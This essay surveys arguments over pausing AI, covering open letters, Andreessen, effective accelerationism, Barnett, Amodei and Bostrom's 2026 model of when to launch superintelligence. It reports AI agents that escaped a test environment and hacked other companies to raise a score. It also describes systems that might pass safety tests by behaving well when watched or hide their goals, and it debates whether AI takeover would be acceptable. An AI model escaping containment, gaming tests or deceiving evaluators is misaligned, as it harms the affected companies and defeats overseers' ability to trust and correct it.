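The March 2023 open letter, which Yudkowsky declined to sign, started a public argument about slowing AI that has continued since. Opponents of a pause took up the old claim that delay leads to deaths. Two more appeals followed, in October 2025 and July 2026, and each time the organisers had to decide what to say about the benefits that might be delayed.

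### The pause letter of March 2023

*Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from the non-profit Future of Life Institute, called on all AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the companies did not. The letter has collected nearly 32,000 signatures.

The signatories thought people would lose little by waiting, because society could enjoy a "long AI summer" while it learned to use well the powerful systems companies had already built. Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) adds that existing products would stay on the market and that the pause would affect only the few companies able to train larger systems. It also argues that a pause can speed up progress, citing the Asilomar conference, after which biotechnology advanced enormously. Robert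 Bradbury had also cited the conference on the Extropians list.

This is a good answer to a company that wants to sell software, but a poor one to somebody who wants to end ageing, because nobody expected GPT-4 to end ageing. The letter contains no estimate of how many people would die if a six-month pause delayed a cure by six months. The Asilomar precedent also fits only partly, because the biologists of 1974 had few commercial rivals. No leading AI company paused. A year later, Aguirre (2024) argued in *The Pause Letter* that haste could itself deprive people of the benefits.

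### The superintelligence statement of October 2025

On 22 October 2025 the same institute published a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence. Bloomberg Law's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) named the Duke and Duchess of Sussex and the political strategist Steve Bannon among the supporters. The ban would last until most scientists agreed that people could build superintelligence safely and controllably, and until the public strongly supported building it. MIRI's conditions for lifting a halt did not include public support.

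The preamble to the *Statement on Superintelligence* acknowledges that AI tools may bring "unprecedented health and prosperity". Supporters of the statement argue that people can have these benefits without superintelligence. Hardin's (2026) press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, quotes several who take this view. The evangelical leader Johnnie Moore wanted powerful tools that cure diseases, and thought superintelligence "completely unnecessary". The historian Yuval Noah Harari agreed. Yoshua Bengio did not go so far. He expected systems better than most people at most mental tasks to help solve major global problems, and he spoke of advancing towards superintelligence safely, which suggests he thought that never reaching it would mean losing some benefits.

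The number of deaths a prohibition would lead to therefore depends on what the permitted tools could do. If they brought half the cures that a superintelligence would, a year's prohibition would lead to half as many deaths as if they brought none, and it would need to cut the risk by only half as much to be worthwhile. AlphaFold, the kind of tool the supporters want, solved a very hard problem in biology. But a cure for ageing may need a system that can plan a whole research programme, and more general tools are closer to what the statement would forbid.

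The institute published an American poll at the same time. Max Tegmark, its president, took it to mean that 95 percent of Americans do not want a race to superintelligence. The poll found that 5 percent supported the present unregulated development, but the other 95 percent may include people with no opinion. A more useful figure is the 64 percent who thought nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable. Hardin does not report any question about cures that a pause might delay.

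### "Pacing the Frontier"

In July 2026 employees of the AI companies published their own letter. It came a week after OpenAI revealed that its agents had escaped a locked testing environment and hacked into at least two other companies to improve their score on a test, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The signatories asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the technical and political means of slowing frontier AI. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet, so the letter itself would not cause the deaths that opponents of a pause attribute to delay.

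In the first sentence, the signatories wrote that "AI could help create a dramatically better future", though nobody can guarantee it. They then suggested that people may need time to get there.

A copy of the list of signatories by akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, had 1,134 names on 28 July, 267 of them anonymous. Soon afterwards, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, gave a total of 1,224 in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. He also reproduced an estimate that 9.8 percent of Anthropic's employees, 3.3 percent of OpenAI's and 1.9 percent of Google's AI staff had signed. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter, and the signatories included OpenAI's chief scientist and Anthropic's chief executive.

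One OpenAI employee, who posts as viemccoy, signed and then addressed "accelerationist followers" who might feel betrayed. The employee affirmed a shared wish to end death and disease and promised to fight any permanent pause. In 2000, Den Otter likewise hoped to escape death and wanted AI researchers to hold back.

Nate Soares of MIRI disliked that the letter began with AI's benefits. He wrote that experts disagree about whether AI has a 2 to 20 percent chance of destroying civilisation or a chance above 90 percent. If engineers disagreed like that about a bridge, the authorities would close it, and nobody would begin by saying that it could greatly improve commutes. He also thought it much easier to build an AI that kills everyone than one that cures ageing. thezvi found this criticism too harsh, though he would have preferred the phrase "potential upside". The letter needed signatures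 from people who had joined these companies because of the benefits, and fewer of them would probably have signed one that began with extinction.

### Andreessen's charge of murder

Marc Andreessen, who runs the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, made a widely quoted case against slowing AI. In *Why AI Will Save the World* (June 2023), he argued that AI would make people better at everything that intelligence helps with, from medicine to raising children. In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (October 2023), he wrote that slowing AI would cause deaths that AI could have prevented, and he called those deaths "a form of murder".

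Marc Andreessen's "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" (2023) listed car crashes, pandemics and deaths from friendly fire in war among the causes of death that AI could fix. These are odd examples to use against the 2023 open letter that called for a pause on training systems more powerful than GPT-4, since a company can build a safer driverless car without training such a system. They count against a ban on AI in general, which almost nobody had proposed.

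"Murder" also implies an intention to kill. If a regulator asks for another year of tests on a new drug, some patients may die before getting it, but the regulator does not want them to die. A defender of acceleration made the case against delay more carefully in an online discussion. If he got cancer and somebody stopped the cure from being developed, he would think that person had harmed him, and calling the harm a missed benefit would not comfort him. Another participant answered that this assumes developing the cure endangers nobody else, which people who want a pause deny.

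Anyone who counts the deaths caused by delay also has to count the deaths caused by haste. By the same accounting, a company that trained a system with a 5 percent chance of killing everyone would be responsible for 410 million expected deaths. Andreessen avoided this conclusion by denying the risk. In the June essay, he called the fear that AI will decide to kill people a category error, because AI is not alive and has no wants. If he is right, a pause cannot reduce the risk of extinction, and even a few deaths caused by delay are reason enough to reject it.

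A system does not have to be alive to do harm while pursuing a goal. A chess program has no wants in the ordinary sense and still beats people who try to stop it from winning. The OpenAI agents that broke into other companies in 2026 were trying to improve a test score in a way their developers had not intended. The incident undermines the claim that a machine without desires will stay where its owners put it, though it is not evidence that AI will kill everyone.

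### The effective accelerationists

Andreessen recommended that his readers turn to the work of two pseudonymous founders of effective accelerationism, or e/acc, along with that of Kurzweil, Kevin Kelly and Nietzsche. The movement formed online in 2022 and chose a name that mocked effective altruism, whose followers had done much to publicise the risks of AI. Its best-known founder, who posted as Beff Jezos, turned out to be Guillaume Verdon, a physicist whose company, Extropic, designs computer chips for AI.

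Verdon and his co-founder argued from physics that matter tends to organise itself into forms that capture and use more energy, and that life and intelligence result from this tendency. They concluded that people should help it along by building greater and smarter civilisations. This conclusion is weakly supported, since a forest fire also uses up energy very quickly and that is no reason to spread it.

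Accelerationists share the Extropians' hope that intelligence will spread without limit and their distrust of governments, but the two groups differ about who should benefit. Most Extropians wanted to live for centuries themselves. Verdon's founding notes contrast e/acc with transhumanism on this point, because e/acc's followers have no particular loyalty to biological life and would be content for other kinds of minds to carry intelligence into space. For someone who believes this, delay mainly means lost growth, and individual deaths matter less. Bostrom had shown in *Astronomical Waste* that extinction would sacrifice far more growth than any likely delay, but his argument assumes that growth stops when humanity dies. An accelerationist who expects machines to continue without humans can reject that assumption.

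### Whether the usual case for delay is utilitarian

The forecaster and essayist Matthew Barnett turned that assumption into an argument against effective altruists who want to delay AI. Barnett (2024), in *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*, compared three moral outlooks: one that counts the welfare of all beings equally, one that values the survival of the human species, and one that cares about people now alive. A long delay seemed clearly good to him only on the second, which he did not hold. Early in 2025 he developed the point in a longer post on the Effective Altruism Forum. He gave the usual case for delay as follows:

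1. An existential catastrophe would destroy nearly all future value, while a delay would cost only a little of it. Even a small cut in the risk is therefore worth a delay.
2. Delaying AI gives people time to make it safe, which lowers the risk that it will wipe out humanity or take control for ever.
3. Delay is therefore right, even though it will cost people now alive some medical advances.

Barnett accepted that this reasoning works for an asteroid, which would leave nobody behind. He objected that an AI takeover would leave the AIs, who might fill the galaxy with beings whose lives go well. The third step follows from the first two only if one also assumes that a civilisation of AIs would be worth much less than a human one. Barnett thought that a utilitarian needed evidence for this assumption, that effective altruists seldom offered any, and that most of them were relying on a preference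 for their own species.

One reader objected that Barnett was the one making a strong claim, since he had given no evidence that AIs would have lives of comparable value. Barnett answered that nobody had evidence either way, so a utilitarian should suspend judgment. Another reader cited Soares's expectation that a takeover would most likely lead to a universe with little or no conscious experience. Barnett answered similar points by saying that many theories of consciousness imply that advanced AIs will be conscious. A third reader thought that AIs that seized power by violence would make worse successors than AIs people had chosen after long reflection. This is a strong reply, because the utilitarian has to judge the AIs that would actually take over, and an AI willing to kill everyone is not a random sample of possible minds.

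The most important reply was that not knowing how good an AI future would be is a reason to wait. If a human future is worth 100, and a future run by AIs is equally likely to be worth 0 or 200, then handing over now is worth 100 on average, the same as never handing over. But if researchers could first find out which value was right, people could choose the better future in either case, which is worth 150 on average. Barnett objected that delay is not neutral, because people would use the time to make AIs serve human interests and so entrench human control. If people would keep control even after learning that the AIs deserved to take over, waiting is worth only 100. He may be right about how people would behave, but his objection is then to what they would do after the delay.

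Some readers defended the preference for humanity. One argued that people alive now want humanity to continue, citing the dread audiences feel at *Children of Men*, in which no more babies are born. The reader added that future AIs have no claim to exist, since not creating them does not harm them. Barnett replied that people spend most of their income on themselves and their children and save very little for distant generations, so the preference cannot be strong. The reader answered that this proves little, because nobody expects one family's savings to affect whether humanity survives. This seems right, since people also spend almost nothing on preventing nuclear war, though few are indifferent to it.

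Barnett then argued that anyone who cares mainly about people now alive has reason to hurry. He worked through an example with a reader who had once put the risk of an AI catastrophe at about 2 percent. If a ten-year pause halved that risk, it would avoid a 1 percent chance of everyone dying. But at about 68 million deaths a year, 680 million people, or 8.3 percent of humanity, would die during the pause. Barnett assumed that AI would have saved all of them. Even if it would have saved only a quarter, the pause would lead to 170 million deaths and prevent about 80 million in expectation.

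The reader agreed that, if future lives count for nothing, a pause is worthwhile only if each year cuts the risk by at least about one percentage point. He expected a larger cut than that. But he can't have been assuming a risk of 2 percent, because at Barnett's death rate no pause longer than about two and a half years would be worthwhile on that basis, even if it removed the whole risk. The two disagreed mostly about how dangerous AI is and how much a year of work would help.

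Barnett also pointed out that a 25-year-old American man has about a 4.3 percent chance of dying before he is 45, which was close to Barnett's estimate of his own chance of being killed by AI in the next 20 years. The reader, in his mid-twenties, put his own chance of dying at 1.5 to 3 percent and thought AI would prevent only part of that. Barnett asked whether he had no elderly relatives he cared about. The reader's self-interest favoured waiting, but an 80-year-old who saw the same risk from AI would have wanted to hurry.

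### Hope, fear and money

Barnett's argument would have been familiar on the Extropians list, where an unsigned message in March 2000 asked why people should resist being replaced by machines. But recent opponents of a pause differ from the first transhumanists in how much they fear AI and how much money they have at stake.

| Who | What they hope for | How they see the danger of extinction | Money at stake | A pause |
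|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky in 2001 | An end to involuntary pain and death | Real, and smaller if Friendly AI comes early | A small charity | Against |
| Andreessen in 2023 | Cures and abundance | A category error | Invests in AI companies | Against |
| Verdon | The growth of intelligence | Less serious than stagnation | Runs a chip company | Against |
| Barnett in 2025 | Cures for people now alive | About a 4 percent chance that AI kills him within 20 years | Co-founded an AI company in April 2025 | Against |
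| Amodei in September 2026 | Cures and much longer lives | Serious enough to slow down | Runs Anthropic | Wants an extra year or two |

Andreessen and Verdon share the hope for the singularity but have little of the fear. Their position is simpler than Yudkowsky's was, because they do not have to explain why building a machine that might kill everyone is the safest choice. Yudkowsky changed sides when he stopped believing his explanation, but Andreessen would first have to change his mind about the danger.

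In the June essay, Andreessen divided supporters of AI regulation into "Baptists", who sincerely fear the technology, and "bootleggers", who expect the rules to protect their business from competitors. The comparison comes from Prohibition, when preachers wanted to ban alcohol and smugglers profited from the ban. His own firm profits if AI companies grow without restrictions, so readers can reasonably suspect him of a financial motive too.

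Money doesn't explain everyone's opinion, however. Barnett published his doubts about delay a year before he co-founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work, so the company cannot have been their source. Hal Finney and the others who attacked Joy in 2000 made similar arguments, though they had no AI company to protect. Transhumanist hopes were enough to produce the argument, but its advocates since 2023 have been much richer.

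### Amodei's extra year or two

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has both high hopes for AI and fears about it, as well as a large financial stake in it. In January 2026 he published *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay on the dangers of AI. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, recommended it more for its remedies than for its warnings. Amodei wrote that stopping the technology, or even slowing it substantially, was untenable, because other companies would build powerful AI almost as soon if one held back, and authoritarian countries would carry on if the democracies held back. He preferred to keep advanced chips from those countries, so that the democracies could use some of their lead to work on safety.

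His objection was about feasibility. The business site Quartz noted that the essay was also a positioning statement by the head of a leading AI company, and highlighted his remark that the enormous sums at stake were a trap. He meant that nobody wants to restrain the race, in which his own company competes, because the prize is so large.

Later in the year Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, compared politicians to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello. He wrote that in four years AI models had gone from barely managing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. If politics cannot go faster, the gap can close only if AI goes slower. In July he signed "Pacing the Frontier", and in September he published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, in which he asked for an extra year or two.

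He proposed that outside evaluators work inside the companies, that the companies coordinate the pace of development, and that countries cooperate. Anthropic committed to the first proposal without waiting for anyone else. Sam Altman, whom Axios calls a leading proponent of acceleration, agreed. He had already said in July, after his company's agents broke out, that AI development might have to slow down to give society time to adapt.

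Amodei still cared about the deaths that delay could cause. In 2025 he told the journalist Alex Kantrowitz that his father had died in 2006 of an illness that was then fatal in about half of cases, and that a few years later a new treatment cured about 95 percent of patients. He was angry when people called him a doomer, because he knew from his own family that people die when a cure comes late.

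The number of people who would die because of the delay he proposes depends on how soon powerful AI would end most deaths. If it did so at once, a delay of one or two years would mean between 62 million and 124 million more deaths. In September 2025 Amodei put the chance that AI would go "really, really badly" at 25 percent. If that meant extinction, which is narrower than what he probably had in mind, a one-year delay would have to cut the risk by about 0.6 percentage points to save as many lives as it lost, and a two-year delay by about 1.1. So even for someone who counts only people now alive, the delay would be worthwhile if it lowered the risk from 25 percent to 23.

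Whether a year or two can do that depends on how much safety research gets done in the time. A comment reprinted by thezvi, from a man he identified only as Nick, suggests that a delay now would achieve more than an earlier one. Nick used to think that slowing down was like slightly delaying a roller coaster, and that a year's pause in the days of GPT-2 (2019) would have changed nothing. He now thinks six more months might decide the outcome, because AI agents have made the best safety researchers he knows so much faster. This is one person's impression, and the same agents speed up the work of making AI more powerful. A slowdown would therefore help most if the companies moved their agents from that work to safety research while it lasted.

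## Bostrom's 2026 calculation of when to build superintelligence

Matthew Barnett weighed a ten-year pause in a few lines of an online discussion. In February 2026 Bostrom examined the same question in a 45-page working paper. He began with the title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. One could equally say, he wrote, that everyone dies if nobody builds it, because most people who ever lived are already dead and the rest of us will die within a few decades.

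Bostrom thought building superintelligence was more like a heart operation than Russian roulette, the comparison opponents of AI companies often make. A roulette player can stop playing, but a patient with badly blocked arteries remains ill if he does nothing. Without surgery he may live for several months, though his small daily risk of dying adds up. Surgery may kill him or give him many healthy years. Whether and when he should have it depends on how dangerous it is, how long he would otherwise live, whether a better surgeon will soon be available, and how much he would enjoy the extra years. Bostrom assigned numbers to the equivalent factors for the whole human population.

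Bostrom took a person-affecting view, counting only people alive now. He also left out what he called "arcane" considerations, such as whether we live in a simulation, what aliens might want, and whether digital minds have moral status.

### The launch rule

The simplest version of the calculation is a choice between building superintelligence today and never building it. Let L0 be the number of years an average person can expect to live without it, L1 the number with it, and p the chance that it kills everyone at once. If nobody builds it, the average person gets L0 years. If somebody does, the person gets nothing with probability p and L1 years with probability 1 − p. Building it gives people more years on average if

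(1 − p) × L1 > L0, which is the same as p < 1 − L0 / L1.

Bostrom took L0 to be 40 years, roughly life expectancy at birth minus the average person's age. For L1 he imagined that medicine would keep everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07 percent a year. At that constant risk, people would live about 1,400 years on average. The highest acceptable p is then 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97 percent.

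That figure depends on the size of the prize, as the same formula shows for smaller ones:

| Expected years with superintelligence | Highest acceptable risk | The same, if those years are twice as good |
|---|---|---|
| 45 | 11% | 56% |
| 60 | 33% | 67% |
| 80 | 50% | 75% |
| 200 | 80% | 90% |
| 1,400 | 97% | 99% |

Bostrom assumed 60 years of remaining life for a case in which the machine failed to stop ageing. Even then, the average person would gain from accepting a one in three chance of death. A slow cure makes little difference. If people kept dying at the old rate for 20 years after the launch, and only the survivors got their 1,400 years, the highest acceptable risk of death would be about 95 percent.

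In this calculation, p is the chance of extinction. Bostrom added that people could tolerate a still higher chance of building a machine with the wrong goals, since such a machine might not kill everyone.

### How long to wait for a safer machine

Nobody has to choose between now and never. If researchers make the machine safer each year, people can wait, as the patient can wait for a better surgeon. Bostrom assumed that the risk falls by a fixed share each year, and that until the launch everyone has the same 1 in 40 chance of dying in any year, which gives an average of 40 years. Waiting a little longer then has three effects on an average person:

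- He gets a little more ordinary life before the launch.
- The launch becomes safer. If the risk is P and falls at a rate r, this is worth r × P × 1,400 years for each year of waiting.
- He may die before the launch. This costs him (1/40) × (1 − P) × 1,400 years for each year of waiting, because he loses the long life only if the launch would have gone well.

The best moment to launch is when the gains have shrunk to the size of the loss. That happens when

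P = (1/40 − 1/1,400) / (1/40 + r).

Suppose the risk falls by a tenth each year, which makes r about 0.105. The formula then gives 19 percent. If the risk starts at 50 percent, people should wait a little over nine years and then launch a machine with a 19 percent chance of killing them all. Other starting points give these waits:

| Risk today | No progress | Falls 1% a year | Falls 10% a year | Falls 50% a year | Falls 90% a year |
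|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 7 months | 8 months |
| 20% | Launch now | Launch now | 8 months | 2.6 years | 1.3 years |
| 50% | Launch now | Launch now | 9 years | 3.9 years | 1.7 years |
| 80% | Launch now | 14 years | 14 years | 4.6 years | 1.9 years |
| 95% | Launch now | 31 years | 15 years | 4.8 years | 2.0 years |
| 99% | Never launch | 36 years | 16 years | 4.9 years | 2.0 years |

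In Bostrom's calculation, a long wait is best only if the starting risk is high and safety progress is fairly slow. If progress is fast, the safety work is soon done, and if there is none, people die during the wait while the risk stays the same.

One commenter objected that Bostrom had picked 1,400 years arbitrarily, and that with a million years the best choice in the model would be to launch at once in nearly every case. But using a million years in the formula raises the risk at which it is best to launch only from 18.6 to 19.2 percent, and shortens the nine-year wait by about three months. The change is small because once the life to be gained is very long, the decision depends on the chance of reaching it.

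The assumption about deaths before the launch matters much more. The model has 2.5 percent of people dying each year, or about 205 million at today's population. The real figure is 0.76 percent, or about 62 million, because most people now alive are young or middle-aged and will die decades from now. Bostrom's average of 40 years of remaining life is about right, but a constant death rate puts too many of the deaths in the first years, which makes a short delay look more than three times as deadly as it would be.

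If Bostrom's formula uses the real death rate and the risk falls by a tenth each year, waiting a little longer is better at any risk above about 6 percent, instead of 19 percent. The death rate among people now alive would rise as they aged. If it had reached 1 percent a year by the time of the launch, the best wait from a starting risk of 50 percent would be about 17 years instead of nine. Bostrom's general approach still holds after this correction, but many of his "launch now" cases become short waits, and his short waits become longer.

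### Discounting, better lives and caution

Bostrom then added three features one at a time. The first is time discounting, which means valuing a year of life less the further off it is. At his rate of 3 percent a year, a year lived a century from now counts for about a twentieth of a year lived today. The 1,400-year life then counts for 33 years, and the 40-year life for 18. The bargain looks far less attractive, so people should wait longer.

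The second feature is the quality of life after superintelligence. The better that life would be, the sooner people should launch. This effect soon levels off, because even a life of infinite quality is worthless to someone who does not live to enjoy it. If risk falls 10 percent a year and the discount rate is 3 percent, the risk at which people should launch rises from 15 percent to 25 percent when life becomes twice as good and to 32 percent when it becomes ten times as good, but it can never pass 34 percent.

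The effect of discounting also depends on the quality of life a person expects. An impatient person who expects only more of the same life cares mostly about the next few years and does not want to risk them. If he expects a much better life, he wants to reach it sooner.

Third, extra years may be worth less the more of them a person has. Few people would accept a coin toss that doubled their remaining life on heads and killed them on tails. Bostrom modelled this with a curve from health economics on which twice as many years are worth about 1.7 times as much.

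The table follows one case, with a starting risk of 50 percent that falls by a tenth each year, as each feature joins the ones before it:

| What the calculation counts | Highest acceptable risk if the choice is now or never | Best wait | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years of life | 97% | 9.4 years | 19% |
| Also a 3% discount | 44% | 11.3 years | 15% |
| Also life twice as good | 72% | 6.7 years | 25% |
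| Also diminishing value of years | 61% | 8.4 years | 21% |

Bostrom concluded that these changes shift the best date without overturning the basic result. The figures for the best wait and the risk at launch support him, at least in this case, but an ordinary discount rate cuts the now-or-never limit from 97 percent to less than half.

The curve for extra years is also rather mild. It implies that a person with 40 years left would accept a 50% chance of immediate death for a 50% chance of living another 102 years. Some people would take that bet, but a mother of young children probably would not. She would refuse more for her children's sake than because of how she values her own extra years, and the curve does not account for her children.

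### Old, sick and poor people

The best time to launch for a particular person can be far from the average. Suppose again that the risk falls by a tenth each year. By the same formula, without discounting, a woman of 80 with a 6 percent chance of dying this year should want the launch once the risk is below about 36 percent. A man of 40 with a 0.2 percent chance of dying should want to wait while the risk is above about 1 percent. Bostrom wrote that people who are old, sick, poor or miserable should generally prefer an earlier launch than people who are comfortable.

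If society gives extra weight to people who are worse off, as prioritarians think it should, the best date moves earlier, because the worst off have less to lose and less time to wait. Poor countries have younger populations, which could favor waiting. Bostrom answered that people in poor countries still have fewer years left on average than people in rich countries, although the gap is smaller than the gap in life expectancy at birth.

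It is harder to say whether being old makes someone badly off. An old man has few years left, but he has already had many. Bostrom rejected the idea that the years a person has already had should count against them. He imagined two people, aged 10 and 20, who will both die at 30 unless treated, and a single dose of the treatment. It seems implausible that the younger one has the stronger claim.

He gave more attention to what he called the "full cup" view, on which dying before about 70 is a misfortune but living far beyond that age adds little. On this view, the launch should come much later, because the old have little to gain and the young could lose their normal share of life. Bostrom replied that extra years look unattractive at 85 because of illness, pain and loneliness, which a superintelligence could remove. He also cited a study of hospital patients aged 80 or over, more than two-thirds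 of whom would give up at most one month of a remaining year in return for excellent health.

The study suggests that old people value their lives more than others suppose. But it also suggests that many are reluctant to give up the time they have, which makes it less obvious that they would be the most eager to gamble it.

### Swift to harbor, slow to berth

Bostrom thought the models so far were wrong to treat safety work as equally productive at every stage. Before AGI exists, researchers have to study weaker systems and guess which methods will still work on AGI. Once they have the real system, they can test it under controlled conditions and use its own abilities to speed up their work. He expected a "safety windfall", a burst of progress that slows as researchers solve the easier problems. In his scenarios, the risk falls at a rate of 70 percent a year at first, then 25, then 5 or 10,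 and finally 2.

Suppose, for example, that a company has AGI with a 20 percent chance of killing everyone if deployed. Four months at the fastest rate bring the risk down to 13 percent, and a year at the next rate brings it to 10. By the simple formula, both waits are worthwhile. After that the risk falls by only 5 percent a year, so five more years would bring it from 10 percent to just under 8. In the model, a person has a 12 percent chance of dying in those five years, so the company should deploy after 16 months.

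Bostrom found that the best pause after reaching AGI usually lasted between a few months and a few years. When he also let the decision-maker speed up the work before AGI, doing so was often worthwhile because it brought the windfall sooner. In one scenario, AGI would have arrived after five years by default, but the best plan was to launch after 1.3 years, including the pause.

Bostrom summed up his advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that people should move quickly to AGI and be ready to slow down just before they deploy it fully. The extra year or two that Dario Amodei asked for in September is about as long as the pause Bostrom's model supports, but Bostrom wanted the pause to come at the end.

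The advice depends heavily on the windfall, which nobody has observed because nobody has built the system yet. It also depends on somebody being able to stop. Bostrom acknowledged that a company that has raced to AGI ahead of its rivals may have only a few months' lead to use for safety work. That company would face the most pressure to deploy just when he wanted it to wait.

Bostrom also modelled safety tests. In this version, the system's initial risk is unknown and equally likely to be 1, 5, 20, 50, 80, 95 or 99 percent. Each time safety work cuts the risk by a fifth, researchers run a test that the system fails with a probability equal to its current risk. By the first test, the average risk has fallen from 50 percent to 40. If the system passes, the estimate drops to about 24 percent, and if it fails, the estimate rises to about 64. The best plan therefore sets out how to respond to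 each test result instead of fixing a launch date in advance.

A real system might pass a test because it behaves well when it knows that people are testing it, and if a dangerous system would always pass, passing is no evidence of safety. Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who writes about AI risk, raised this kind of worry against Amodei in *Full speed ahead!*. He thought that a misaligned superintelligence might well hide its goals or abilities, and that research, some of it by Amodei's own company, already suggested this.

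### How a pause can go wrong

Bostrom wrote that his models treat the date as if somebody could set it, which nobody can. He listed more than a dozen ways that trying to set it might do harm. If a pause comes too early, people may think it was pointless and refuse a later one that would have helped. Work may move to less careful companies or countries. An exemption for national security could move AI from civilian to military hands. Chips and algorithms may go on improving during the pause, so that progress afterwards is dangerously fast. Enforcing the pause could require a powerful apparatus of control.

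Which of these dangers matter depends on who does the pausing:

| Kind of pause | What Bostrom liked about it | What worried him |
|---|---|---|
| The leading company uses up its own lead | It needs no new agency and ends when a rival catches up | It may last only months |
| One government imposes a moratorium | It can last longer | Bureaucracy, military projects, and a ban that outlives its purpose |
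| Countries agree on a prohibition | Good inspection could keep military projects from escaping it | It may become permanent, or lead towards a global tyranny |

He thought the United States and China might manage a more modest pause if their companies were equally advanced when dangerous systems were about to appear. Both could suspend large training runs for a fixed period, perhaps with inspectors checking that the biggest data centres were idle.

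Bostrom also worried that people would keep putting the launch off, as a swimmer who means to get into cold water can keep deciding to wait one more minute. Whoever controls the launch might always be healthy and middle-aged, and so always prefer to wait another few decades.

A commenter suspected that the model had the same problem. If the model's answer today is to wait three years, people could run it again next year, when those then alive would still have an average of 40 years left, and get the same answer. But the answer depends on the risk, which will have fallen by then, so the wait shrinks to two years and then one unless safety research stalls. Repeated postponement is still a real danger if decision-makers don't follow the formula.

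The warnings about pauses are plausible, but Bostrom did not estimate how likely each was. He also did not make a matching list of the ways rushing to AGI could go wrong. He acknowledged that a failed campaign for a pause could have good effects, such as more money for safety research.

### A deal that kills 97 percent

In a footnote, Bostrom allowed readers to understand p as the expected share of humanity that dies at the launch. A commenter objected with the example of a machine that will certainly kill 97 percent of people and give the other 3 percent 1,400 years each. The average is 42 years per person, which is more than 40, so by the simple rule people should accept, though nearly everyone would find this monstrous.

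The commenter then argued that Bostrom's gamble is worse. If 3 percent of people survive, about 246 million can have children and rebuild, but if everyone faces a 97 percent risk together, probably nobody will be left. The commenter concluded that anyone who gives even slight weight to future generations should prefer the monstrous deal to the gamble.

Bostrom made three replies. He said that the simple model was meant to show only that a launch at a 97 percent risk raises life expectancy if the assumptions hold, not that such a risk is acceptable, which is why he went on to more complicated models. He also thought that killing a random group of people might differ morally from letting technology advance, even if the numbers were the same. Finally, he said that some people care about equal outcomes as well as equal chances, and that the commenter's deal leaves a few people with everything.

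The first reply is correct, but it does not answer the objection, because the later models also lead to large risks. The commenter pointed to a case in which the risk starts at 50 percent and falls by 5 percent a year. In that case, the best plan in the basic timing model is to launch after about nine years, with a 32 percent chance that everyone dies. The expected number of deaths is the same as if about a third of humanity were certain to be killed.

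The second reply explains some of the horror, since most people think killing is worse than letting people die. But somebody would also have to switch on a machine with a 32 percent chance of killing everyone. If the difference between killing and letting die matters, it also counts against the launch, and the years-of-life calculation leaves it out.

A related objection is that not everyone might get the 1,400 years. Some commenters feared that whoever controlled the machine would keep its benefits, or use it to hold everyone else in permanent servitude, which they thought could be worse than death. If only a quarter of people get the long life and the rest live out their ordinary 40 years, the average is 380 years. The simple rule then still permits a risk of up to 89 percent, even though three-quarters of people would be risking their lives for no extra years.

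### Children and the world going on

Besides more years of life for themselves, people want their children to be happy, and most would like the world to continue after they die. Bostrom discussed concern for relatives in the paper. A grandmother who would gain from an early launch may prefer a later one for her grandson's sake, while he may prefer an earlier one for hers. Bostrom thought these wishes roughly cancelled out.

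That may be right for relatives who are alive, but it leaves out the wish for humanity to continue. One critic asked what politicians would say if everyone in the world became infertile but lived happily until death, and was confident they would call it a catastrophe. It would not count as a loss in Bostrom's calculation, because nobody now alive would lose a year of life.

Bostrom agreed that people have such wishes and said these wishes belonged in the analysis he had set aside. But he argued that governments act more as if they cared only about living citizens than as if they cared equally about everyone who might ever exist. They spend far more on present comforts than on storing nuclear waste safely, and they leave their debts to later generations. Another reader supported this view, citing falling birth rates and a survey by Schubert and colleagues in which people, when asked in the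 plainest way, did not rate extinction as uniquely bad.

The critic answered that caring less about future people is very different from being indifferent to extinction. This seems right, and even a little concern changes the result. One commenter rebuilt the basic timing model for people willing to give up a tenth of their own life expectancy for future generations. When the risk starts at 50 percent and falls by 5 percent a year, the best selfish plan gives a life expectancy of 774 years. Giving up a tenth of that allows a wait of about 22 years instead of nine, and cuts the risk at launch from 32 percent to 16.

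The same critic pointed out that the calculation would have been a terrible guide for earlier generations. Suppose that in 1300, people with 30 years left to live could have tried a spell that would probably have killed everyone but had a 3 percent chance of letting them live for 1,400 years. By the simple rule they should have tried it, and almost certainly nobody would have been born since. People who are glad their ancestors would have refused have some reason to include their own descendants in the calculation.

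Other readers asked why the paper gave so little space to safer ways of living longer, such as research on ageing without superintelligence, or cryonics, the freezing of the dead in the hope of reviving them. Bostrom had modelled a sudden fall in ordinary death rates and found that it lengthened the best pause, though not greatly unless people discounted the future only a little. If most age-related decline stopped within five years, he wrote, it might make sense to wait 50 years for AGI, but he did not estimate how likely this was. He replied that progress against ageing would be a good way to make a longer wait worthwhile, but that it had been slow so far. He added that few people chose cryonics even though existing methods might work.

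### Consent and the missing half of the analysis

Häggström, an admirer of Bostrom, was shocked by the paper. He read it as a case for rushing ahead, made by a man whose earlier work had taught many people to care about quadrillions of future lives. He called the passage that restricts the analysis to existing people a "deniability clause", because it lets Bostrom disown any reckless conclusion as just the result of a calculation. Häggström thinks researchers are responsible for which half of a problem they publish first, especially when the other half may come too late.

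He also doubted that the model describes what people want. He expected most ordinary people to find it absurd to be asked what chance of dying in an AI disaster in 2030 they would accept for the prospect of living to 1,000. Defenders of the model could say that these people misunderstand their own interests, but he thought that imposing a 95 percent risk of death on people for their own good was an ugly kind of paternalism.

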